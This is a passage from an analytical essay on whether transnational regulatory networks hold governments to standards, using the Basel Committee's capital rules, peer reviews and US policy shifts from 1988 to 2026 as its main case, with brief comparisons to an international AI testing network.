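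The last two mechanisms operate inside the country. *Domestic allies* (legislators, judges, companies, campaigners) can cite the commitment against their own government, and foreign attention can embolden them. Slaughter repeats the South African judge Richard Goldstone's account that judges under apartheid asserted their independence more readily when American Bar Association observers sat in the courtroom. For this to work in the AI network, allies would have to cite the commitment their government made to other countries, and an American company that wants a better-funded CAISI can argue for that without mentioning the commitment.

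*Insulation from ministers* lets an agency decide for itself whether to keep to a standard. A central bank with its own statute can keep to one that the finance minister dislikes, whereas Lutnick could replace CAISI's tasks in one statement. But insulation also invites the complaint that unelected officials are taking rules from abroad. Murphy and Skinner (2025), in *Sovereignty and Legitimacy in International Banking Law*, describe how a controversial proposal from American bank regulators recently prompted that complaint about the Basel rules.

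### A condition for keeping a standard

Most of these mechanisms fit into a simple comparison. Let g be what a government gains by departing from a standard, for instance by pleasing its own companies or keeping a finding secret. Let q be the chance that peers notice the departure, and s the cost that they or the markets impose if they do. Let b be the benefits that the government would lose by departing. A government that departs gets g, but it can expect to pay q·s and it gives up b. So it keeps the standard when

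q·s + b ≥ g

If g is zero or less, the government keeps the standard on its own. Critics of international organisations have long suspected that many states are in this position and join only bodies that ask for what they would have done anyway. Anchoring requires g to be above zero but no larger than q·s + b.

For example, a standard might oblige each member to share its test results with the others. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are in arbitrary units.

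| | Large member | Small member |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that peers notice (q) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost they or markets impose (s) | 4 | 8 |
| Benefits lost (b) | 2 | 5 |
| Total holding it to the standard (q·s + b) | 4 | 9 |
| Gain from departing (g) | 10 | 6 |
| Outcome | departs | keeps the standard |

The large member has its own testers and leading developers, so it can do without the others' results, and it gains a good deal by keeping its own results secret. The small member would also like to keep its results secret, but it depends on the results the others send.

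Suppose the members introduce a peer review thorough enough to notice every departure. With q at 1, the large member's total rises from 4 to 6, which is still short of 10, so better monitoring alone cannot hold it to its commitments. The others would also have to raise s from 4 to 8 or make the pooled results worth three times as much to it.

If 4 of the small member's 5 units of benefit came from the large member's results, b drops to 1 when those results stop. The small member's total is then 0.5 × 8 + 1 = 5, which is below its gain of 6, so it departs too. Whether a network survives a large member's defection therefore depends on how much of the common benefit that member supplied. Keohane's argument is strongest where the other members can supply the information themselves.

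### Verdier's objection

The law professor Pierre-Hugues Verdier disagreed with Slaughter on these points, and summarised his case in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009). He argued that regulators cannot pursue the best global policy for its own sake because they answer to legislatures, courts and voters at home. When domestic firms object to a standard, g goes up. *The political economy of financial regulation* found, using leaked voting records from the Basel Committee, that the probability of a regulator opposing a proposal rose by 30% if its country's leading bank opposed it.

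Specialised regulators also lack the authority to offer a concession on trade in return for one on banking, which would be an obvious way to raise b. So they water the standard down, or the powerful states impose the one they prefer. Nobody can then monitor or punish departures from it, which keeps q and s low. Verdier expected such standards to unravel over time.

In his case studies, networks did fairly well where the members' interests converged, as when regulators in developed markets cooperated against securities fraud or reduced delays in reviewing international mergers. Networks struggled when a standard made some members worse off or gave them an incentive to cheat.

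The AI network faces both kinds of problem. Once the American, British and Singaporean testers had agreed how to extract an answer from a model's output, none of them had anything to gain by doing it differently, so g was close to zero. But a government can gain by withholding a finding that embarrasses a national champion or that an intelligence agency wants to keep secret. Slaughter herself excluded matters of vital national security from what networks could settle, and the American institute's work has moved steadily toward national security since 2025.

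Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) defends networks against Verdier, whose view it sums up as the claim that they are "basically ignorable". It points to a long list of achievements, including bank capital rules, accounting standards and mutual recognition in drug regulation. The list is evidence of activity and some performance, but Verdier was asking what happens when a regulator comes under pressure to drop a standard. Zaring (2009), in *What Makes Networks Effective*, noted that scholars disagree even about what counts as a network's success. On whether networks can hold governments to their commitments, Verdier has the stronger argument in theory, though his prediction that commitments will unravel can be tested against the Basel record.

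### What the condition omits

The inequality treats a government as one person making a single calculation, but in practice ministers, agencies and legislators each make their own. Domestic allies can be included as a reduction in g, because they make departure less attractive. Insulation fits less well, because it takes the decision away from the minister with the large g. Officials who have absorbed the standard as part of their profession may never make the calculation.

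A government may also fail to meet a standard because it lacks the money, staff or information to do so. Abram and Antonia Chayes, whom Slaughter cites, argued that states generally tend to comply and that such shortages explain many failures. Training might help in these cases, but threats do not.

When a commitment includes wording such as “as appropriate”, hardly anything a member does counts as a departure that its peers could notice. A powerful member can also have the standard rewritten and then keep to the new one. Judged on performance, that member would look excellent, and the change would show up only in an assessment of purpose.

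Nobody can measure q, s, b or g for a real government, so a claim of anchoring has to rest on conduct. The new government must have wanted to drop the commitment, as shown by evidence such as a speech, a draft order or an attempt to cut the budget, and must then have kept it. There must also be evidence that the network was part of the reason, such as officials citing their foreign counterparts or a minister complaining that the country would lose too much by leaving. Without such evidence, the next best is a similar government outside the network that faced the same pressure and dropped the same commitment.

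## How does the Basel Committee get supervisors to follow standards that are not law?

Bank supervisors have been agreeing on common standards in Basel for half a century, long enough to test Verdier's expectation that such standards unravel. Their committee was a response to a bank failure. In June 1974 the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt in the late afternoon, when it was still morning in New York. Banks that had already paid Herstatt in German marks that day did not receive the dollars it owed them. Franklin National Bank collapsed in the United States the same year. At the end of 1974 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10) countries set up a committee of supervisors. The economist Charles Goodhart writes in his history of the Committee that the governors were thinking mainly of Herstatt, the turmoil in currency markets that followed, and whether international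 capital flows could last.

The members first met in February 1975 and have met three or four times a year since, according to the Basel Committee's own history. Their 1975 paper, known as the Concordat, divided responsibility for supervising a bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries between the supervisors in its home country and the host country. Membership has grown from the G10 to 45 institutions in 28 jurisdictions.

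Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions “do not have legal force”. It relies on its members' commitments to put its standards into domestic rules by a date it sets and to have their implementation reviewed. Members also promise to promote global financial stability and “not solely national interests”, which would be much harder to check. The Committee decides by consensus, so a member can block a standard it dislikes, and a member that later departs from a standard has usually already accepted it.

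Each member sends one senior official, typically a deputy governor or head of supervision, who should have the authority to commit their institution. A group of central bank governors and heads of supervision endorses major decisions and appoints the chair. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, provides a secretariat in Basel. Most of the secretariat's staff are on loan from the members.

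The charter dates from 2013. Supervisors negotiated their first capital standard and followed it for years before they had a charter, so the charter's written commitments cannot explain why they complied.

### From an agreed ratio to a domestic rule

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors and other creditors do. In the early 1980s, during the Latin American debt crisis, the Committee worried that the largest banks held too little capital while their risks grew. Its members also wanted to remove the advantage that banks gained from lax national rules. They published a proposal in December 1987, and in July 1988 the G10 governors approved the Basel Capital Accord, later called Basel I. It called for banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

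Under risk weighting, a bank needs less capital for a safe asset than for a risky one. The example below applies the Accord's main weights to a small invented bank.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of industrial countries' governments | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to banks in those countries | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Home mortgages | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Business loans | 300 | 100% | 300 |
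| Total | 700 | | 420 |

The bank needs capital of 0.08 × 420 = 33.6, and at least half of that must be core capital, which is mainly shares and retained profits. If it has only 30, its ratio is 30/420, or 7.1%. To reach 8%, it can either raise another 3.6 from investors or sell 45 of its business loans and buy government bonds, which lowers the risk-weighted total to 375.

The supervisor could also solve the problem without any change at the bank. If she lets it count another 4 units of some doubtful item as capital, the ratio rises to 34/420, or 8.1%. If she halves the weight on 100 of the business loans, the total falls to 370 and the ratio is again 8.1%. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2016), a country can announce the Accord's 8% minimum and then loosen it through its definitions of capital and risk.

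The Committee could not require any bank to hold capital, so each member had to write the ratio into its own rules. American regulators issued their guidelines in January 1989, and the European Community adopted a directive on the ratio that December. A bank that fell short then had to answer to its own supervisor under domestic rules, even though the standard did not legally bind states. In September 1993 the Committee confirmed that the G10 countries' banks with substantial international business were meeting the minimum.

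### The 1987 agreement between American and British regulators

The Committee's members had been discussing capital for years without agreeing on how to define it. American regulators were under particular pressure because Congress wanted stronger banks after the debt crisis, while the banks complained that stricter rules would lose them business to foreign rivals, especially Japanese banks, which had much lower capital ratios. In January 1987 the American regulators and the Bank of England jointly proposed a common definition of capital and a common set of risk weights.

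The proposal changed the choice for other countries because any large international bank needed to do business in New York and London, where regulators could take a foreign bank's capital into account when it applied to open or expand. A Japanese bank might therefore have to meet the Anglo-American standard even if Japan had not agreed to it. By joining, Japan could still bargain over the details.

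Japan joined, and its officials won a concession on what counted as capital. Japanese banks owned large holdings of shares that had risen far above their purchase price, and the final Accord let banks count 45% of such unrealised gains as supplementary capital. This made the 8% minimum easier for Japanese banks to reach while the Tokyo stock market was high, but their capital shrank along with the gains after share prices began to fall in 1990.

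The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that American policymakers had used the Accord to shift costs onto Japanese banks. If they are right, the 8% rule is a poor example of peers persuading one another, because two members had first agreed on terms that the rest could hardly refuse. But that pressure explains only why Japan accepted a common rule, not the rule's terms, which Japan negotiated in the Committee.

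### Contact, market access and reputation

Believers in networks stress regular contact among officials more than any other source of compliance. In Basel this contact has a practical side. Basel II, a more detailed standard that the members agreed on in 2004, let large banks use their own models to calculate risk, so supervisors in several countries might have to approve the same bank's model. In 2006 the Committee issued guidance on how home and host supervisors should share information. A supervisor who ignored the common standard would have made this shared work harder for herself and the others.

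For a long time after 1988, though, the officials concentrated on writing standards and paid little attention to how countries applied them, as Andrew Walter points out in *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response*. Members could notice through their contact with one another that a country defined capital loosely, but nobody had the job of checking.

Conditions on foreign banks have more force. Under the Basel framework, a host country reviews whether a foreign bank's home supervision is adequate, partly by checking compliance with Basel standards. According to Jones and Zeitz (2017), in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, if the home regime fails this review, the host can make the bank set up a separately incorporated subsidiary instead of a branch. A group with branches can raise money where it is cheapest and lend it where returns are highest, while subsidiaries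 cost more to run. The bank therefore has a reason to press its own government to adopt the standards.

South Korea and Taiwan had no seat on the Committee in 1988, but both adopted the Accord. Chey (2007), in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*, attributes this mainly to fear that foreign regulators would close their markets to banks that did not comply, rather than to pressure from investors, which many economists had expected to drive adoption.

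Investors and rating agencies have some influence too. A policy brief from the IIMA, a Japanese research institute on monetary affairs, describes regulators in poorer countries who adopt Basel standards to attract foreign capital, keep an investment-grade rating and stay on good terms with the International Monetary Fund, even where the standards suit their banks badly. An Indian central bank official quoted by Jones and Zeitz feared that Indian banks would be at a disadvantage abroad if India's rules were seen as weaker. China's state-owned banks championed Basel II at home partly because it helped them attract foreign investors and improve their credit ratings.

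The pressure is weaker on a large jurisdiction whose banks already look sound. In 2014, after the Committee criticised the EU's rules, the rating agency Fitch said full compliance was important for restoring investors' confidence in banks' risk-weighted figures, but expected it to be difficult because the EU would have to change its law (The Global Treasurer, *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch*, 2014). The EU authorities replied to the Committee that every bank in its sample remained well capitalised even after correcting for the differences between EU rules and the Basel standards. If that was right, investors had little reason to demand new legislation.

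### Peer review since 2012

The financial crisis of 2007–09 showed that the capital ratios banks reported could be unreliable. The Committee's own analyses found a worrying degree of variation in how banks calculated risk-weighted assets, and many investors stopped believing the figures. The members agreed on a stricter standard, Basel III, in 2010, and in January 2012 their governors and heads of supervision endorsed the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP). Under RCAP, the Committee tracks whether each member adopts the standards on time, and teams of supervisors from other members examine whether its domestic rules match them. The Committee now reports members' progress in adopting the standards on a colour-coded public dashboard.

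An assessment starts with a self-assessment questionnaire that the member fills in. The assessment team then compares the member's rules with the Basel text, visits the officials responsible and talks to some banks. Where it finds a difference, it assesses how much the difference raises the capital ratios that a sample of international banks report, now or in the foreseeable future. The member must show that a difference does not matter, and it gets no credit for stricter rules elsewhere unless they directly fix the problem. A separate review team and then the Committee itself check the findings before publication.

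The teams give each component of the standard, and the standard as a whole, one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. In October 2025 the Basel Committee renamed the third grade "partially non-compliant" to make the order of the grades clearer.

Americans and Europeans were helping to grade one another at the same time for the Committee's reports on the EU and the United States, both published on 5 December 2014. A Canadian official led the assessment of the EU, with an American expert on the team. The head of the Swiss supervisor led the assessment of the United States, with experts from the European Commission, Germany, Italy, Sweden and Britain.

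| Grade in 2014 | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 components | 7 components |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| Overall | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The EU's worst grade in the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) was for its rules on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other price. Banks must hold capital in case such a contract loses value because the other party's credit weakens, but EU law exempted contracts with several kinds of customer. The assessment also objected that banks using their own risk models could permanently exclude some assets, such as government debt, from those models. It criticised lower risk weights for loans to small businesses too, regardless of the economic case for them.

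The EU authorities praised the assessors' rigour and accepted that the derivatives exemption was a material departure. But they declined to propose changing the law while the Committee was revising its standard on the subject. They argued that the assessors had misread the Basel text on mortgages and insurance subsidiaries or gone beyond it.

The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) for the United States found that American rules lacked a number of detailed requirements for banks that used their own credit models. American regulators proposed amendments on 18 November, before the grade was final. The Committee had moved the cut-off date to the end of the month under a procedure that allows members to make such corrections. The assessors wrote that they would have judged that component more harshly without the amendments. This is about the clearest evidence in the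 Basel record of peers changing what a powerful member did, since no foreign government was likely to shut American banks out over the missing requirements.

Other differences remained. The Basel rules on securitisation (the pooling of loans into tradable securities) then used credit ratings, but Congress had forbidden American regulators to rely on them, and the agencies could not overrule Congress. The agencies also kept a temporary rule on market risk past its expiry date, although they had written it themselves, and promised to revisit it after the Committee finished its own review. The assessors could therefore get officials to change only what was within the officials' power, and only some of the time. Reuters (2014) reported that the Committee gave the United States the better overall grade because American deviations had a limited effect on financial stability and gave the country's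 banks no big competitive advantage.

Every other member that the Committee had assessed by then was compliant, including Singapore, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Australia and Canada. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* called the EU the “global laggard”, although the EU often claimed to lead on global financial standards. The EU was also by far the largest member, with banks that held about 52% of the world's banking assets.

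Besides carrying no penalties, the reviews cover only the rules, not whether supervisors enforce them or banks obey them. In the EU, the assessors worked from summary statistics, to protect the identity of individual banks, and did not check the quality of the data. But the Committee has kept the programme going and extended it to newer standards. In December 2025 it graded Britain largely compliant on stable funding and large exposures, as Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reported. Two months earlier, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20, had concluded that despite the monitoring, members had still not achieved full, timely and consistent implementation of the reforms made after the financial crisis. Mondaq's *Regulatory Monitoring* summarises its interim report,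 which covers Basel III among other reforms.

The Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) mainly makes peers more likely to notice when a member departs from a standard. It adds little to the consequences of departing beyond embarrassment.

### What studies of compliance found

Four studies tested why countries follow Basel standards, and they measured rather different things.

Ho (2002), in *Compliance with International Soft Law*, used data on 107 countries to study which ones implemented the 1988 Accord. Market forces explained part of the pattern, which he took as support for the idea that reputation makes countries comply. His most robust result was that democracies were consistently more likely to implement the Accord. Corruption and divided government seemed to make implementation less likely. Countries that had been through a banking crisis were also less likely to implement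 it, so he rejected the explanation that governments had learned from past crises.

Adoption is weak evidence of how strictly a country applies a rule. For his 2004 thesis, *The effects of international soft law on state behaviour*, Quillin therefore built a database of how 18 developed states interpreted the Accord between 1988 and 2000. Most had implemented it in some form by 1991, ahead of the deadline, but states with weaker rules before 1988 tended to interpret it more weakly. Most exceptions followed an acute banking crisis or pressure from private financial markets. Quillin's evidence suggests that the Accord set a minimum for national rules but did much less to make them alike. It required almost no change from the stricter states, so their compliance shows little about how much peers can influence a state.

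Hyoung-kyu Chey's 2006 thesis, *Compliance with international regulatory regimes*, compared Japan, South Korea and Taiwan from 1988 to 2003. Chey called compliance cosmetic when the authorities helped banks meet the letter of the rule while escaping its purpose, as the supervisor in the worked example could. All three countries complied formally for most of the period, but Japan's compliance was cosmetic throughout. Chey found a high degree of real compliance only in Taiwan in the early 1990s and in Korea from the late 1990s. Foreign pressure and markets secured formal compliance with the ratio, but real compliance required domestic authorities that were able and independent enough to enforce it on their own banks.

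Jones and Zeitz looked at countries outside the Committee, where peer pressure among members should matter least. They used surveys of 100 jurisdictions to count how many of ten Basel II components and eight Basel III components each had adopted by 2015. Seventy-one had adopted some of Basel II, but the average was 3.5 components. Forty-one had adopted some of Basel III, and the average was 1.3 components. These figures may be too high, because the countries reported their own progress and those that had adopted more may have been more likely to respond.

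They then tested possible reasons in simple regressions, using 2008 data for Basel II:

- A country with at least one bank operating abroad had adopted about 1.15 more components of Basel II than a similar country with none.
- Countries with deeper financial sectors adopted more. A difference of one standard deviation in private credit relative to the size of the economy went with about two more components.
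- The share of banking assets in foreign hands made no significant difference, and neither did banks' existing capital.

Jones and Zeitz concluded that the standards were too complex for many supervisors and poorly suited to countries with small financial markets. They tested most factors one at a time because the sample was small and the factors overlapped. Their estimates therefore cannot separate the effect of foreign ambitions from that of other traits of countries with large banks, but the result on banks abroad fits what Chey found in Korea and Taiwan.

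### Peers or market power?

Scholars who doubt that peer ties are strong emphasize market size. Beth Simmons argued in 2001 that large financial centres use the threat of exclusion to make others adopt their rules. David Singer argued in a 2007 book that regulators in those centres seek international rules because a crisis forces them to tighten standards at home, and they then try to make foreign competitors carry the same burden. Daniel Drezner, also in 2007, argued that global standards depend on agreement among the governments with the largest markets, and that international bodies mostly help to spread what those governments have decided.

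The 1987 agreement fits all three arguments well. So does the Accord's spread to more than 100 countries by the late 1990s without any enforcement, because most of them had no seat at the meetings and their banks still wanted access to New York and London. The 2014 grades also fit. Members with smaller markets complied, while the EU kept its exemptions and lost no market access. The United States had promoted Basel II but had still not fully implemented it by 2012, according to Lyngen (2012).

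Slaughter and other advocates of networks can answer that market power explains who sets the rule better than it explains how members behave afterwards. In November 2014 the American agencies proposed amending a rule that had been final for more than a year, in response to findings by a team of foreign experts and with no obvious threat of exclusion. China, which by then had one of the world's largest banking systems, was graded compliant. Members also adopted the standards as a package, while non-members picked a few components. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Committee selects members partly for the importance of their banks, and countries with large banking sectors adopt more of the standards anyway.

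Market power is the more convincing explanation for why a country adopts a standard at all. Peer ties seem to have a smaller effect that comes later, when officials who already accept the standard decide how closely their detailed rules will follow it. Peer ties work best where those officials can change the rules themselves. Neither market power nor peer ties have done much to stop a large member whose legislature wants an exception.

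## Did Basel standards survive changes of government?

Governments have changed many times in the Basel Committee's member countries since 1975. Most of those changes don't test peer ties, because the incoming ministers did not object to the capital rules. In the United States in 2017, however, there was a dispute over the rules, and both sides put their positions in writing.

### The United States in 2017

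Donald Trump first took office while the Committee was trying to finish Basel III. The members had spent about a year arguing over how far banks could rely on their own risk models. Daniel Tarullo, a Federal Reserve governor appointed by Barack Obama, was negotiating for the American central bank.

On 31 January Patrick McHenry, a Republican and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, wrote to the Fed's chair, Janet Yellen, that the Fed “must cease all attempts to negotiate binding standards burdening American business” until Trump had appointed officials who would put American interests first (Reuters report in Insurance Journal, 2017). He named the Financial Stability Board, the Basel Committee and the international association of insurance supervisors, and complained of “global bureaucrats in foreign lands” (Duke University, *Increasing Transparency at the Financial Stability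 Board and Basel Committee*, 2017). He was asking for a temporary withdrawal (ABA Banking Journal, *Rep. McHenry to Yellen*, 2017), but Smith (2017), in *Read the Full Cease and Desist Letter a Senior Congressman Just Sent*, noted that even a pause would delay the pending limits on banks' freedom to judge the riskiness of their own assets.

Yellen answered on 10 February that the Fed had the authority and the responsibility to consult its foreign counterparts. She reminded McHenry that the standards were not binding and that the Fed had sometimes adopted different rules. She added that taking part let the Fed shape the standards in ways that helped American financial stability and American firms. Five days later she defended the talks again at a hearing of McHenry's committee. *Yellen defends Basel co-operation before Congress*, a report in the trade magazine Risk, described the exchanges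 as ill-tempered.

In the passages that Reuters quoted, Yellen defended the talks as useful and, in effect, harmless, since they committed nobody. She did not argue that the United States owed the other members anything, which weakens the case for peer influence. Her real protection was the Fed's independence. McHenry could embarrass her at a hearing, but he could not change the Fed's tasks unless Congress passed a law.

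On 3 February, between the letter and the reply, Trump signed an order on financial regulation (White House, *Executive Order 13772*, 2017). Its principles included preventing taxpayer-funded bailouts, fostering economic growth and advancing American interests in international financial negotiations. He also asked for a report on the laws, treaties and regulations that stood in the way. He did not order a withdrawal from the Basel Committee, but a Treasury that agreed with McHenry could have used the review to recommend one.

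In its June report, *A Financial System That Creates Economic Opportunities*, the Treasury supported finishing Basel III, and in particular a global floor under the capital of banks that use their own models, to “promote a more level playing field for U.S. firms”. But it wanted American regulators to delay two standards that the Basel Committee had already agreed, on trading risk and stable funding. It also wanted the international bodies to have narrower mandates and to consult the public earlier.

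The Treasury also proposed bringing several American rules down towards the Basel minimum. For instance, American regulators had set their capital surcharge on the largest global banks at roughly twice the international level. They also required those banks to meet a leverage ratio (capital as a share of all exposures, without risk weights) of 5% or 6%, when Basel's minimum was 3%. *Scrap the gold plate*, also in Risk, called this a move to converge on global standards, with one big exception. The Treasury wanted to leave central bank deposits, US government bonds and some client collateral out of the leverage calculation, which would have made the American version weaker than Basel's in that respect. *US learns to play the Basel game* warned against taking the review for an endorsement of global standards, and noted that Switzerland, Britain and Sweden also had stricter rules than Basel's.

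Meanwhile the talks continued. Tarullo resigned in April, and Jerome Powell, a Republican whom Obama had appointed to the Fed's board, took over the negotiations. Trump later nominated Powell as chair. Randal Quarles, Trump's appointee as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in November that the deal “was quite close before I stepped into the building”, according to Fox Business' *Trump Team Keeps Approach to Global Financial Rules, for Now*, a Wall Street Journal report from January 2018. McHenry told the same reporter that he had wanted to stop Obama appointees such as Tarullo from negotiating, and that Trump's own people should be free to deal with foreign regulators as they saw fit.

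### The agreement of December 2017

The governors and heads of supervision endorsed the last part of Basel III on 7 December 2017, after almost two years of often tense negotiations, according to American Banker's *Global regulators agree on capital ‘floor’ for remaining Basel rules*. They revised the rules on credit, operational and derivatives risk and set a start date of 1 January 2022, with a five-year phase-in, according to BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017). The most disputed item was the output floor, which prevents a bank that uses its own models from reporting risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the Committee's standard method would give.

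The small bank in the earlier worked example had risk-weighted assets of 420 under the standard weights. Suppose they are 270 under its own model. Without the floor, it needs capital of 0.08 × 270 = 21.6. With the floor, it must count at least 0.725 × 420 = 304.5, so it needs 0.08 × 304.5 ≈ 24.4. According to Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* (2017), the floor limits the capital saving from models to 27.5%.

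European banks used such models more. Debevoise expected in *Basel Committee Finalizes Post-Crisis Capital Reforms* (2017) that the package would raise requirements significantly for many of them, although the average effect across all banks was small. The largest American banks already had a higher floor. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the financial crisis, requires them to calculate their ratios both by the standard method and by their own models and to meet the tougher result, as Holland & Knight explains in *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026). An American bank with the same assets as the one in the example would already have needed about 33.6.

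The output floor put little burden on American banks but a considerable one on their European competitors. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin welcomed the agreement the same day because it would help level the playing field for American firms, according to Mondo Visione's *US Treasury Secretary Mnuchin's Statement On Basel III* (2017). Months earlier, GlobalCapital's *Leave the Fed alone* had called McHenry's complaint about Basel "frankly ludicrous", since European banks in particular saw the rules as favouring the United States.

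An administration hostile to international bodies completed a Basel agreement that its predecessor had started, but pressure from other members may not have been the reason. By June the Treasury wanted the agreement for its own reasons. Peer pressure may have mattered more between January and the autumn, when Fed officials kept negotiating before Trump's own appointee had arrived. Even then, the Fed's legal independence and Powell's presence throughout are enough to explain the continuity. Other financial regulators behaved in much the same way. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, under a chairman Trump had chosen, increased the number of international standard-setting committees led by its officials from five to seven, and said it did so to promote American interests.

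The United States also got some of what it wanted on timing. The Treasury had asked for a delay in the trading-risk standard at home, and in December the governors moved its start for everyone from 2019 to 2022, saying that banks needed time to build systems and that the Committee had to review the calibration. American pressure may have had little to do with the decision, but the delay the Treasury wanted no longer conflicted with the international timetable. The American agencies promised only to consider how to “appropriately apply” the rest of the package, in the Federal Reserve's *U.S. banking agencies support conclusion of reforms to international capital standards* (2017).

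### Other changes of government

Britain and Japan offer only weak evidence that Basel standards can survive a change of government. Tony Blair's Labour government took bank supervision away from the Bank of England after the 1997 election, and David Cameron's coalition moved it back after 2010. Both changes concerned which British body should supervise banks, and neither government set out to drop the Basel minimum. In 2009, while the Committee was drafting Basel III, Japanese voters ended decades of almost unbroken rule by the Liberal Democratic Party. The new government wanted easier credit for small firms, which could have conflicted with strict capital rules, but it did not try to take Japan out of the Committee. The record of these cases is thin, and at most they show governments keeping a standard they had little wish to abandon.

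The later American record is more useful because two governments with opposite aims had to write the same 2017 agreement into domestic rules. In July 2023, under Joe Biden, the agencies proposed a version that went beyond what the Committee required. Most of the banking industry opposed it, and according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026), it failed because members of Congress and some Fed governors also opposed it. After Trump returned to office, the agencies withdrew that plan and proposed another on 19 March 2026.

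| Plan | President | Estimated change in large banks' required capital | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Biden | Up 16% | Failed |
| 2024 revision | Biden | Up 9% for the largest global banks | Never became a rule |
| March 2026 | Trump | Down by up to 4.8% | Not yet final |

The first two estimates come from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) and the third from Holland & Knight. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) puts the increase in the 2023 plan at up to 20%. The 2026 figure covers three linked proposals, including a new surcharge formula for the largest banks, so it does not isolate the effect of the Basel rules.

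A country can cut capital requirements without breaching the Basel standard, because the Committee sets a minimum and American rules had been well above it in several places. *Mondaq's Basel III Endgame Evolution (2026)* describes the 2026 plan as a second full attempt to implement the 2017 agreement, and as closer to the international text on household and business lending than the Biden administration's plan. It would be mandatory mainly for the largest banks, which is also defensible because the Committee designed Basel III for internationally active banks.

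On at least one point, American regulators kept to the Basel standard despite objections from their own banks. A bank can usually cancel an unused credit card limit at any time, so American banks hold no capital against such limits. The Basel Committee's text counts 10% of the unused amount as an exposure, and the 2026 proposal uses the same figure. A customer with $10,000 of unused credit would therefore add $1,000 to the bank's exposures before risk weighting. The banks asked the Fed to reconsider and warned that they might have to offer less credit. Regulators replied that nobody could be sure banks would cancel the limits during a crisis. Portfolio reported in December that bankers and lawyers no longer expected major changes to the final text. However, the regulators' argument was about risk, and a purely domestic agency could have made it.

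### Late and partial adoption

Supervisors have a poorer record of adopting the standards in full and on time. Under Basel II, American agencies required only the largest banks to adopt the new rules, and only in their most advanced form. Most other banks stayed on older rules. *Nationalist bank regulation from the US is the rule, not the exception*, a GlobalCapital comment article, claims that the Dodd-Frank Act then overshadowed Basel III. The Treasury's 2017 report supports that view, concluding that the Fed's annual stress test, which estimates a bank's losses in a severe recession, was the tightest constraint on most large American banks. High capital at those banks is therefore weak evidence of Basel's influence, because the Fed would probably have demanded it anyway.

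The final Basel III rules have fallen further behind schedule. When the pandemic began, the governors postponed the start by a year, to January 2023. The EU applied most of the package from January 2025, but its law kept the derivatives exemption and the lower weights for small-business loans that the Committee had criticised in 2014. In 2025 the European Commission put off the trading-risk rules until January 2027. The Bank of England also postponed most of the British version to January 2027, to see what the United States would do. European banks had already asked for this kind of coordination on the day of the agreement, when the European Banking Federation (EBF, 2017) called for harmonised implementation worldwide and for an EU version that would not harm the economic recovery. When every large member of a shared standard waits for the others, each can use the others' delay to justify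 its own.

In early December 2026 the United States still had no final rule. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported that the March proposal contained no compliance deadline, which would make it hard for banks' risk teams to get money for the work. In November the Fed asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit from the advocacy group Better Markets, which accused Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, of meeting Wall Street chiefs in secret to shape the rules. *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026) reported the Fed's argument that the suit was premature because the rules were still pending. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the agencies would finish shortly, which Portfolio took to mean before the end of the year. Under the 2017 timetable the phase-in was due to end in January 2027, but American banks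 would not have begun it by then.

### The climate network that the Fed left

On 17 January 2025 the Fed withdrew from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), in which central banks and supervisors study how climate change affects finance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, followed on 21 January. Both agencies stayed on the Basel Committee, which is also a network of their peers. Comparing the two cases helps to separate the effect of regular contact from everything else that keeps a member in a network.

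Central banks and supervisors formed the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) at a climate summit in Paris in December 2017. It is voluntary (Mondaq, *Federal Reserve and FDIC Withdraw From the Network*) and had 144 members across more than 90 countries by December 2024 (Yung, *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium*). BusinessWorld's *Global central banks’ green push hits hurdle as Federal Reserve drops out* reported that it had mostly produced reports, including scenarios that supervisors use to estimate the economic effects of climate change.

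| | Basel Committee | NGFS |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | Standards that members promise to adopt | Reports and climate scenarios |
| American part in the work | Helped to write the main standards | No seat on the steering committee, led no workstream |
| American membership by January 2025 | About 50 years | About 4 years |
| What American banks gain | Minimum rules for their foreign competitors | Nothing comparable |
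| The Fed's public position | Consulting foreign supervisors is part of its job (2017) | Much of the work lies outside its legal mandate (2025) |

The Federal Reserve (2025) gave a single reason, that the network's work had "increasingly broadened in scope" beyond the Fed's statutory mandate. The reason has some merit, because Congress has told the Fed to supervise banks, and capital is central to that job. But the Fed had decided in 2020 that its mandate allowed it to join, and the law had not changed since. The explanation therefore depends on how much the network's work had grown, and the Fed's short statement gave no examples.

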